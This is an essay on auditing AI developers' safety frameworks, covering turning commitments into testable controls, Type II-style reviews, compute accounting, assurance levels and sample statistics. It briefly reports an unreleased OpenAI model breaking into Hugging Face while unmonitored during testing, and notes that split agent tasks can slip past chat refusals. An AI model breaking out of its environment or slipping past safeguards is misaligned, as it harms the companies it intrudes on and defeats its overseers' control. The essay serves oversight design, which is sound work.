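The option that takes the least work is to grade the commitments as written, with a pass or fail or a grade such as "partially compliant". Nobody has to draft anything new, and the public can compare the grades directly with the framework. This works well for a definite commitment, such as Anthropic's rule that it must publish a Risk Report within 30 days of the date the report covers. When a commitment is vague, the reviewer has to decide what it means, and a company that gets a bad grade can reply that it meant something else. The company also learns little about what to fix.

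Alternatively, the company can turn its commitments into controls before the review. It first sets objectives, the concrete outcomes needed to keep each commitment. It then identifies the controls that already serve each objective and designs any that are missing. In an example invented by Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, stays accurate after release. Their five controls include appointing two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and notes any deviations.

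Controls are easier for staff to follow than vague requirements, and when a control fails, the company can see what to repair. But drafting controls costs money, especially if the company hires a firm to do it, and the company may have to redraft them before the next review. Rigid controls could also slow the company's response to a new risk. In the illustration, the reviewer marks each control as implemented or not. That would be enough for a Type I report, but a Type II reviewer would need a separate result for each of the year's four threat reviews.

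In the third method, the reviewer rates how mature the company's processes are, usually on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues apply such a scale to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. A company at level 1 makes few or no forecasts. A company at level 3 makes them consistently and uses them in management decisions. A company at level 5 makes forecasts that are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. The company sets a target, often level 3, and complies if it reaches that level.

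A maturity rating suits complicated work that a short list of steps can't capture, and it encourages companies to keep improving. It is also expensive, and it can lead a company to refine its processes when it needs a single fix. The rating could hide a serious lapse, since a company that usually makes good forecasts might still get level 3 after skipping the forecast before its most important release.

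For a minimal review, Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the commitments as written, and for more ambitious reviews, they suggest using a light or comprehensive set of controls. None of their suggested packages uses maturity ratings. Controls are the natural choice for a Type II equivalent because a reviewer can count how many cases were examined and how many failed.

### One commitment turned into controls

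OpenAI's framework contains a commitment that converts well into a testable control: "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations." These are automated tests that indicate whether a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group then decides that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper investigation.

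This commitment doesn't contain the word "may", but an auditor would still have to establish what "covered", "deployment" and "suite" mean. "Covered" includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and significant changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them. It also includes agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, so "deployment" can't only mean a public launch. For such an agent, the deadline is the day staff start using it for work. The framework doesn't list the tests in the "suite", so the controls have to refer to a dated internal list.

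The objective could be that no covered model goes into use until the Safety Advisory Group has received valid test results for it and recorded a decision. The controls below would serve that objective. The tests, the report and the group's role come from OpenAI's framework. The remaining details, including most of the owners, are illustrative.

| Control | Owner | Record | Auditor's test | Exception |
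|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether each new or changed model is covered before it goes into use | Preparedness lead, or the Safety Advisory Group if unclear | Dated register entry with reasons | Compare the register with the computer logs of every model version in use | A version in use with no earlier decision |
| Fix the list of tests, and the scores that indicate a threshold, before testing | Head of evaluations | Locked, dated list | Compare its date with that of the first results | A test or score changed after results arrived, without an approved reason |
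| Run every listed test on the version to be deployed, with the strongest settings and safety refusals largely removed | Evaluation team lead | Logs of versions, settings and scores | Match the logs to the list and the deployed version; rerun some tests | A test that is missing, late, too weak or on the wrong version |
| Send all the results to the Safety Advisory Group | Evaluation team lead | Capabilities Report and time of submission | Trace the scores back to the logs | A missing or altered score, or a late report |
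| Decide what to do next, with reasons | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Signed minutes | Read the minutes; compare their date with the first use | No decision, no reasons, or a late decision |
| Block any covered model that has no recorded decision | Head of deployment engineering | System settings and a log of overrides | Try to deploy a dummy model without a decision | A successful bypass or an unauthorised override |

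The auditor should take the list of models from the computers that run them, not from the evaluation team, for the same reason the payroll company's auditor needed the personnel department's list of leavers.

Suppose the logs list 40 model versions in use during the year, but the register has entries for only 39. The missing one is an older model that customers can now fine-tune. The product team regarded fine-tuning as a new feature, not a new model. The missing entry is an exception because OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of a covered change, and it remains an exception even if later tests find nothing worrying.

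Another version is a smaller model distilled from (trained to imitate) a larger one that OpenAI had already found to be below the High threshold. Staff recorded that they had no reason to expect a significant increase in capability, and ran no new tests. OpenAI says such models ordinarily need no additional safety measures, so the auditor would probably accept the lack of new tests after checking the staff's reasoning.

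Another version passed every test, but the team had tested a copy saved three weeks before training finished. The control requires tests on the version to be deployed, so the auditor would record an exception. OpenAI's one-sentence commitment doesn't settle whether testing the earlier copy is acceptable, though the framework refers elsewhere to testing the "deployment candidate model".

OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group without causing an exception under these controls, as long as the group made its decision on time. A company that wanted its review to cover such cases could add a control requiring leaders to record their reasons before the model goes into use.

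### Commitments that resist conversion

Controls are much harder to write for OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The obvious objective is that the remaining risk is small enough, but the framework doesn't specify how small.

A reviewer could test some of the work around that judgement. OpenAI says it will identify how each harm could come about, match safeguards to it, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. A Safeguards Report then sets out how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The reviewer could record an exception if a safeguard missed its required level, or if the report left out a route to harm that staff had identified. But two experts could read the same complete report and disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, which is a question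 for an adequacy review.

OpenAI's commitment for "Critical" models sounds firmer, because it says OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached this level for hacking. According to Constantin, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) intended to prepare models for deployment, and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. A reviewer would need to know what work counts as "development", and whether the duty to halt began with the suspicion in August or the conclusion in September. OpenAI could answer both questions in a sentence or two, but would have to do so before the next case.

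### The case for discretion

Developers have good reasons for wanting some discretion. Anthropic's original policy set a figure of 1% for the computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, and it also specified the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 because specific methods can quickly go out of date and the science couldn't support a precise margin. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which might miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

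Strict rules can make safety work worse. Anthropic says that the three-day delay to its 2024 tests gave staff time to improve their methods and produced better evaluations. A compliance reviewer would have to record the delay as an exception, though most people would presumably accept it in return for better tests. The company now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise discretionary language, accept that it may be pragmatic when the technical questions are so uncertain.

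But a company can keep its discretion and still control how people use it. Instead of saying that it "may consider" a pause, a developer could promise that a named officer will decide within five working days of a worrying test result. The officer would have to read the evaluators' report, write down the reasons for the decision and the main evidence against it, and send a copy to the board. A reviewer could test each step without judging whether a pause was right. Deadlines can work the same way. If the officer could extend a deadline in writing before it passed, Anthropic's three-day delay would have complied with the rule, while a team that let the date slip without an extension would still have broken it.

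Both companies already do some of this. OpenAI says it will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, publicly acknowledges the change, and remains more protective than the competitor. Anthropic can redact its public Risk Reports, but it must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

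Staff could paste the same written reasons into every decision, so a reviewer should check that the reasons refer to the model in question and to the evidence available at the time. The framework also needs a control on how its rules are interpreted. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the officer could reinterpret a rule after somebody had broken it, an exception could be recorded as compliance. The company could prevent this by counting an interpretation only if the officer wrote it down before the conduct it covers.

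Recording discretionary decisions also can't stop people from making wrong ones. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. A written decision would have shown who made that judgement and why, but the model might still have escaped.

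OpenAI has since replaced that judgement with a rule. Constantin reports that monitoring is now mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. A reviewer could compare the list of training runs with the monitoring logs and count the runs that went unmonitored. So at least some safety work is mature enough for definite rules, though following them can take substantial computing power.

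### Who should write the controls?

Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a professional firm it hires, to prepare the controls before the review. The company is the obvious choice to write them because it knows its own systems, its staff will operate the controls, and it has to sign the assertion that they worked. But it also has an incentive to choose controls it will easily pass. OpenAI, for example, could cover its commitment on testing before release with a single control requiring a Capabilities Report for each flagship model. The company might then pass every year while smaller models and internal agents went untested.

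The reviewer shouldn't write the controls either, since they would then be judging their own work. An outside body could publish a common set, which would make developers easier to compare and leave each less room to choose easy controls. But developers have made different commitments, and a set that all of them accepted might require little more than they already do.

A reasonable compromise is for the company to draft the controls, with help from a firm that won't conduct the review, and for the reviewer to assess them before the period begins. The reviewer would check whether every commitment has controls and whether those controls would be enough to keep it. The company should also publish a list of every commitment in its framework, showing the control for each or stating that there is none. It could leave out details that would help an attacker.

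Anthropic's promised annual review shows why such a list is needed. The review will cover the policy's "main procedural commitments", but the policy doesn't identify them. If Anthropic chooses them after the year is over, it can leave out the commitments it failed to keep.

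## What would a Type II review of a safety framework involve?

A Type II review would test whether a developer followed its safety framework throughout a stated period, using the developer's records, staff and systems as evidence. Most of the steps carry over from SOC 2. Setting the boundary of the review and getting complete lists of events would be difficult, because an AI developer has many models, changes them constantly, and can use one for months without outsiders knowing.

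Larkfield, an imaginary developer, wants a review of its conduct in 2027 and has already turned its commitments into controls. Its most important control is a release gate, which bars any model version from use until a safety committee has seen that version's test results and recorded a decision.

### What the review covers

Larkfield could keep the review small by limiting it to its flagship model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, explains how the resulting finding can be correct but misleading. A developer has many models at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools that may have broader permissions than the public product. Suppose the reviewer confirms that Larkfield tested its public chatbot thoroughly, while its engineers are using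 a more capable, untested agent that can edit the company's code. A reader who took the finding about the chatbot as a finding about Larkfield would be making the mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

Testing a single configuration can be similarly misleading, because a model's behavior depends on the software around it, such as its standing instructions, the filters on its answers and the tools it can use. If the reviewer tests the chatbot in March and Larkfield loosens a filter in April because it was blocking chemistry students, the March results no longer describe what customers are using, even though the model is the same. A reviewer therefore has to check that the tested configuration matches the live one and track later changes.

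Brundage and colleagues describe two further mistakes. One is to assume that components that are safe separately will be safe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when an agent program splits the task into steps. The other is to infer from good security on the public service that the computers storing the model's weights are also secure. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters.

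For these reasons, the review should cover the whole company, or at least every model the framework applies to, wherever it runs. If Larkfield could choose the scope, as management does in SOC 2, it could leave out the internal agents. It may have good reasons for some exclusions, such as a model that runs in a customer's own data centre, but the report should name each exclusion and explain it, even if the explanation is that the company refused access. The reviewer should also be able to widen the scope during the year if something unexpected turns up.

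### The period and the assertion

A year is a sensible period for Larkfield's review to cover. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that rate, a three-month period might not include a major release, while a year would include about three. A company that wanted a first result sooner could start with six months.

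The reviewer should be hired before the review period begins. Gomez and colleagues give an example of an audit finding in which a company had deleted records of conversations, under its normal retention rules, before anyone could use them to investigate an incident. A reviewer hired in January 2028 might find that Larkfield had lost much of its evidence for 2027 in the same way. So Larkfield and the reviewer should agree beforehand which records Larkfield will keep and for how long.

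Illinois has made annual outside audits compulsory, but it hasn't specified what period they must cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which includes a duty to follow the framework. That duty starts on the same day as the audit requirement, so an auditor who began work immediately would have almost no conduct under it to examine. Nothing in the Act prevents an audit at the end of 2028 that covers the whole year, which would be much closer to a Type II report.

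When the period ends, Larkfield's chief executive signs the assertion. Besides the usual statements about the controls, it should list any failures the company knows of and state that the company gave the reviewer complete lists of events. Illinois prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The threat of a fine should make executives more careful, but an executive who has never heard of a model can leave it out in good faith. The reviewer therefore can't treat the signature as proof that the lists are complete.

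### Finding every event

The reviewer needs six lists, and for each one a source that somebody other than the list's author controls.

| Events in 2027 | Larkfield's list | Where the reviewer could look for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Research team's register | Job logs from the computing clusters; invoices from cloud suppliers |
| Evaluations | Evaluation team's results | Logs of the computing time tests used; contracts with outside testers |
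| Releases | Product team's launch list | Deployment logs; public announcements |
| Internal deployments | Register of internal models | Logs of which models staff and software called; interviews |
| Incidents | Safety team's incident log | Monitoring alerts; customer complaints; messages to on-call engineers |
| Exceptions granted | Waivers that managers approved | Overrides in the deployment system; emails |

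The list of evaluations matters because a team could run a test five times and send the committee only the most reassuring result. "Exceptions granted" are occasions when someone with authority allowed a colleague to skip or delay a step. Some exceptions may be legitimate under the framework, but the reviewer has to see all of them to judge which ones are.

The Illinois law will create some useful records for comparison. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If Larkfield's summary mentioned an agent that wasn't in its register, the reviewer could ask why. The incident reports will be less helpful, because most of the law's definition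 of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The state would probably never learn of a screening program that failed for months without causing harm.

A harder problem is a model that appears in none of the lists. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking how a company used its computing power in order to look for significant activity it hasn't disclosed. Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 AI chips. Over a year they provide 876 million chip-hours. The reviewer adds up what Larkfield can explain:

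| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Training runs on the list | 310 |
| Answering customers' requests | 390 |
| Smaller research experiments | 90 |
| Idle time and repairs | 50 |
| **Total explained** | **840** |

The remaining 36 million chip-hours are only about 4% of the total, but they are enough to run 10,000 chips for 150 days. Poor bookkeeping might explain the gap. The reviewer should still follow it up, because a company that can't say what its computers were doing may not know about all of its own models.

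Compute accounting is much worse at detecting small projects. A team that adapted an existing model using 1,000 chips for a day would use 24,000 chip-hours, less than 0.003% of the total. No reviewer would notice that in the sum, yet the adapted model might have lost its safety training. It would be easier to find once people started using it, because the reviewer could take a random sample of requests from Larkfield's internal network, identify which model version answered each one, and check whether that version is in the register. Compute accounting is also difficult to do well, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take claims about computing power largely on trust in their less demanding audits.

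Staff are another source, since an engineer may mention a model that no manager thought to list. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay, or doubt that speaking up will change anything, so interviews should be private and people should have an anonymous way to report. At their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would also pay bounties to whistleblowers who reveal computing power that the company hasn't accounted for.

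A company determined to hide a model could probably still do so, for example by training it on computers rented through a firm unknown to the reviewer. Innocent omissions, like the test transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed in 2026, are likely to be more common. Comparing two independent lists is a good way to find them.

### Matching evidence to tests

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources of information into four tiers. Each would help to test Larkfield's release gate in a different way.

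| Tier | Examples | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements | Confirm that the committee exists, who sits on it and what it can block |
| Procedural: how the company puts its policies into practice | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | Match a dated decision to each model version |
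| Operational: what happens day to day | Interviews, walk-throughs, message threads, meetings the reviewer attends | Find out whether members read the results and whether anyone put pressure on them |
| Technical: the models and the systems around them | Evaluation results, system logs, tests the reviewer runs | Check that the tested version is the one in use; rerun tests; try to get round the gate |

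The least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues suggest would use only structural sources. A reviewer couldn't use these alone to trace one model through the gate from start to finish, so the review would fall short of even a Type I report. Their most comprehensive version uses all four tiers, and a Type II review would also need all four if the framework has technical controls.

Gomez and colleagues argue that an auditor without operational information can assess only how controls are designed, not whether they work. That seems slightly too strict for a release gate, because approval tickets, which Homewood and colleagues put in the procedural tier, are evidence that the committee made a decision and when. But tickets don't show how carefully the committee reviewed the model. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, which Gomez and colleagues cite, audits of operations found that staff systematically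 failed to follow documented procedures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, also acknowledges that safety documentation describes intended designs and gives a limited view of how systems perform under stress.

One of the simplest and most useful technical tests compares fingerprints of a model's weights. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file containing the weights, and changing even one weight changes the code. If the fingerprint in the test records matches that of the model in use, the evaluation team tested the right version. Larkfield could calculate the fingerprints while the reviewer watched, without handing over the weights.

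Rerunning a safety test is more complicated because the reviewer needs a nearly identical version of the model, the original questions and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Models also don't give the same answers each time. If Larkfield recorded 41% on a hacking test with a threshold of 50%, and the reviewer got 44%, Larkfield could still have reported its result honestly. The two sides should decide before the rerun how large a difference would count as an exception.

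These tests don't all require deep access to the models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels of access:

- black-box access, in which evaluators send questions to a model and see only its answers;
- grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internal workings;
- white-box access, which includes the weights, the training data and the development documents.

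Black-box access to the model would be enough to review most of the release gate, if the reviewer could also see the logs, decisions and messages. A Type II review could therefore expose less of the model than a thorough search for dangerous capabilities would. It would expose more of the company, though, and some of Larkfield's managers might find that harder to accept.

If Larkfield withholds a record without adequate justification, the reviewer shouldn't assume the control worked. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences from such refusals. Similarly, under ISAE 3402, an item the auditor can't test counts as a failure.

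### When the framework changes during the period

Suppose Larkfield replaces version 2 of its framework with version 3 on 1 July 2027. Under version 2, the release gate applied only to models for customers. Version 3 extends it to agents that only staff use, and gives the committee until 31 July to review agents already in use. The reviewer should judge each event by the version in force when it happened. So it is not an exception if staff used an agent in May without a release decision, but it is one if the committee fails to review that agent by 31 July.

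Some events span two versions of the framework. Larkfield might test a model in June, under version 2, and release it in July, when version 3 requires an extra test. A good framework would include a transitional rule for such cases. Without one, it makes sense for the reviewer to apply the version in force on the day of release, because that is when the gate is supposed to work. The report should state that the reviewer made this choice.

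Changes that weaken a framework need closer attention. If Larkfield missed a required test in May and removed the requirement in July, the missed test is still an exception. The reviewer should also check what was awaiting approval when the company made the change, in case the change removed a rule that would have blocked a launch that week. In Illinois, developers will have 30 days to publish a material change to their framework and a justification for it, so the public may not know for several weeks which rules apply. The reviewer will need the internal record of who approved the change and when.

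This would be a practical problem for real developers. A review of Anthropic's conduct in 2026 would have to cover versions 3.0 and 3.4 of its policy and any versions that applied before and between them. The report should list each change, its date, and whether it made the company's duties stricter or looser. Otherwise a reader might credit Larkfield with reviewing its internal agents all year.

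### Annual, event-triggered and continuous review

The period a review covers and the timing of the reviewer's work are separate choices. To review all of 2027, a reviewer could visit Larkfield once the following January, visit at each major release, or receive data from Larkfield's systems throughout the year.

An annual visit is the cheapest and most familiar option, and it works reasonably well for things that change slowly, such as who sits on the committee. But a fault that began in February might continue for eleven months before the reviewer found it. Staff may also behave differently when they expect a visit, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". For example, the committee might hold proper meetings in December and skip them for the rest of the year.

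Testing a whole period is a partial remedy, because good behaviour in December can't create genuine records for March. Someone could still backdate minutes for meetings that never happened, so the reviewer should compare the dates in documents with the times that computer systems recorded automatically. Unannounced visits during the year would also help.

A planned release or a serious incident can also trigger a review. Homewood and colleagues point out that this timing can be an advantage if staff are more careful under review, because they will then be most careful when the company is about to release a model. However, a review could delay a launch, which companies will resist, and problems can grow unnoticed between events. A company that defines the trigger itself might also avoid a review by calling a new model an update.

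In a continuous review, software checks records as they appear and could raise an alert within minutes if someone deployed a model without a committee decision. Continuous review suits filters and settings, which can change every day, but is much less suitable for judging whether a committee discussed the evidence properly. It also takes a large investment, and Gomez and colleagues note that somebody then has to audit the auditing software. Staff who know that the reviewer can read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

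Brundage and colleagues would time each review by how quickly its subject changes, with deep assessments of governance once or twice a year, reviews of major events as they happen, and automated monitoring of the fastest-changing systems. Larkfield could use all three to produce one annual report. The reviewer would attend some release meetings, receive deployment logs automatically, and do the remaining interviews and tests after the year ended. If money is short, Larkfield should fund the automatic logs first, because it can't recreate them later.

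### Findings, opinion and publication

The reviewer sends draft findings to Larkfield so that it can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting the company's responses, so readers can see its objections and how the auditor handled them. For each exception, the reviewer should state what happened, how long it lasted, what caused it, and whether the company or the reviewer discovered it. Readers have more reason to trust a company's controls when the company finds its own failures.

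Larkfield should decide before the review what it will do about failures. Homewood and colleagues describe three options: carry on as normal, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The second option seems best for a first review. If the release gate failed, for instance, Larkfield could stop releasing models until it had repaired the gate. A company in a hurry might make a superficial repair, so the reviewer should test it before releases restart.

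The opinion would have the same parts as in a SOC 2 Type II report. The Illinois law is looser and requires the auditor to state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. Under that law, an auditor could leave out a missed test they thought was immaterial, whereas under ISAE 3402 the report would list it as an exception.

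Illinois auditors must also give a detailed assessment of the developer's "internal controls". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't otherwise define the term. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that these controls could include a chief AI safety officer, documented procedures for escalating incidents, and periodic internal reviews of compliance. An auditor could confirm in a day that Larkfield had all three, but would need much longer to find out whether they worked all year. Either check might count as a detailed assessment, so the first Illinois audits could be much closer to Type I than to Type II.

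Companies that have a choice about publication could disclose nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. In Illinois, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The developer also sends the redacted report to the state, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full report. A developer may make redactions that are necessary for purposes such as protecting its trade secrets, and it decides which redactions are necessary.

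Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. For a Type II review, the public summary should also state how many times each control was supposed to operate, how many of those times the reviewer tested, and how many exceptions they found. These numbers would rarely help an attacker or a competitor, and without them the public couldn't tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

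### How much assurance would the review provide?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their forecasts of when each level would be ready date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal information about that system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
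| AAL-2: moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; extensive automated monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
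| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can find obvious problems, such as a conflict between a policy and the company's documents, but they can't tell whether staff do what those documents say. At AAL-4, they should be able to detect deliberate deception by a company with plenty of money and strong reasons to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need that level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

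The levels measure confidence, whereas "Type II" describes what a review covers, so they don't correspond exactly. A Type II review couldn't work at AAL-1, because its main purpose is to find gaps between documents and practice. The closest match is AAL-2, at which auditors read release checklists and decision records, interview staff, reproduce some of the company's tests, and base their conclusions mostly on direct evidence. One sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2 is that the company followed its release gate "for this deployment". A Type II reviewer would need to conclude the same about the whole year's deployments.

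An AAL-2 audit can't detect undisclosed training runs or hidden systems, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. A Type II review should therefore borrow compute accounting from AAL-3, at least for large training runs. It could otherwise do less than an AAL-2 audit, because reviewers wouldn't have to search for dangerous capabilities themselves, or judge whether the company's argument for a model's safety was convincing, unless a control required it. They might spend the savings on covering more systems for longer, so $1 million is probably closer to the minimum than to the likely price.

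Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by a date that has passed, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an audit labeled AAL-2. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's work on automated research may have come close in its access to documents and data, but it addressed only one kind of risk and didn't test the company's controls over a period of time.

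More attempts are likely. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes plans for his new institute to run pilot audits, although it doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. Stan reported that six companies agreed with the White House to hire auditors by the end of December. Those companies will have to decide how much to show the auditors. An audit based only on policy documents and a few meetings will reach AAL-1 at best.

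### When should the findings expire?

A SOC 2 Type II report covers a fixed period. A finding that a company's controls worked from January to December 2027 will still be true in 2030, but it may no longer help someone decide whether to trust the company.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. The auditor would list those conditions, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower one until the auditor carried out another review. Companies with information security certificates already have to maintain their controls between audits, and an aviation company may need an amended approval when it changes its organisation or activities.

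Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Frontier developers change their systems far more often than most regulated companies do, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new review. If every new filter setting invalidated the findings, they would rarely stay valid for more than a few days. But if only a new flagship model did, Larkfield could give its existing model control of its code and keep the certificate.

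The simplest approach would be to separate conclusions about the past from conclusions about the present. The finding that Larkfield followed its release gate in 2027 doesn't need to expire, but a statement that its current models are within tested limits should lapse when a model changes materially. Larkfield could publish a short list of events that would make the annual report a poor guide to the present, such as replacing the committee, weakening the framework or starting to use a far more capable agent internally. It would then announce any such event within a few days of it happening. This would be more useful than the bridge letters that companies write after SOC 2 reports, because readers would know in advance which changes the company had promised to disclose.

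### A mock result

During 2027, Larkfield put 46 model versions into use that needed a committee decision under one version of the framework or the other. Forty were for customers and six were agents for staff. Part of the reviewer's report might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Larkfield's safety framework from 1 January to 31 December 2027: version 2 until 30 June and version 3 from 1 July. All models the framework covers, including those that only staff use. The review excludes the physical security of the cloud supplier's buildings |
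| Control | The safety committee records a decision, based on tests of the same version, before a model goes into use. For staff agents already in use on 1 July, the deadline is 31 July |
| Test | Compared Larkfield's register with its deployment and network logs. For all 46 versions, checked the date of the decision, the test results and the fingerprint of the model |
| Result | One exception. Staff began using a coding agent on 9 August, but the committee made no decision until 20 October, 72 days later. The agent was missing from the register, and the reviewer found it in the network logs. No exceptions for the other 45 versions |
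| Management's reply | "The research team thought of the agent as an experiment and did not register it. Tests in October placed it below all our risk thresholds. Since 10 January 2028, our deployment system has blocked unregistered models." The reviewer has not tested this change |
| Opinion | Qualified. Except for staff agents from 1 July, when nothing stopped employees from using an unregistered model, the release gate was suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period |

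One exception in 46 can be enough for a qualified opinion. This one was among only six staff agents, and Larkfield might never have noticed it, because the committee reviewed only the models in the register.

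## How much can be learned from safety controls that operate only a few times a year?

A reviewer can find out what a safety control did last year even if it operated only four times. But four successes are weak evidence that it will work the fifth time, and some of the most important commitments in AI safety frameworks have never applied.

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, deployed 46 model versions in 2027. Suppose only four were major new models, the kind most likely to cross a dangerous threshold, and Larkfield's release gate worked for all four.

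### How auditors choose sample sizes

The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office and federal inspectors general publish for audits of government agencies, has a table of sample sizes for controls that operate weekly or less often. It draws on the AICPA's guide to audit sampling.

| How often the control operates | Occasions in a year | Occasions to test |
|---|---|---|
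| Quarterly | 4 | 2 |
| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 4 |
| Twice a month | 24 | 3 to 8 |
| Weekly | 52 | 5 to 9 |

If a control operates only once or twice a year, the auditor may need to test every occasion. If it operates daily, an auditor who expects no failures can test a random sample of 45 items. If all 45 pass, the auditor can be 90% confident that the control fails no more than 5% of the time. Reaching the same conclusion requires a sample of 78 if one item fails and 105 if two fail.

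The small numbers in the table are for hand-picked items and have no such statistical backing. Auditors can accept numbers this small because they have other evidence, which often counts for more when a control operates infrequently. In a financial audit, for example, they check the accounts as well as the controls.

Larkfield's four releases are few enough for a reviewer to check them all, and testing only two would be a poor choice. If the company had skipped the gate for one major model, a reviewer who picked two releases at random would have a 50% chance of missing it.

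### What a clean record proves

If Larkfield's gate has the same probability p of failing at every release, and the outcome of one release doesn't affect the others, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so Larkfield's clean record lets a reviewer rule out the highest rates, though the gate could still be unreliable.

The reviewer first picks a small probability, α, and then finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly that chance of happening:

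(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a release gate works in all of n releases, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − α^(1/n), at a confidence of 1 − α. For 90% confidence, α is 0.1. With four releases, 0.1^(1/4) is about 0.56, so the limit is about 44%. A gate that failed 44% of the time would still have about a 10% chance of working four times in a row.

If the gate failed once, the reviewer has to add the chance of exactly one failure and solve (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = α numerically for p.

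| Occasions tested | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 68% |
| 12 | 17% | 29% |
| 25 | 9% | 15% |
| 45 | 5% | 8% |

Medical researchers have the same problem when they try a treatment on a few patients and see no side effects. Carter and Woolson derive the formula for such trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (2004). Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients on cisplatin received a protective treatment and none lost any hearing, researchers could be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with that treatment was below 31%. They couldn't conclude that the rate was near zero, and Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on so little data.

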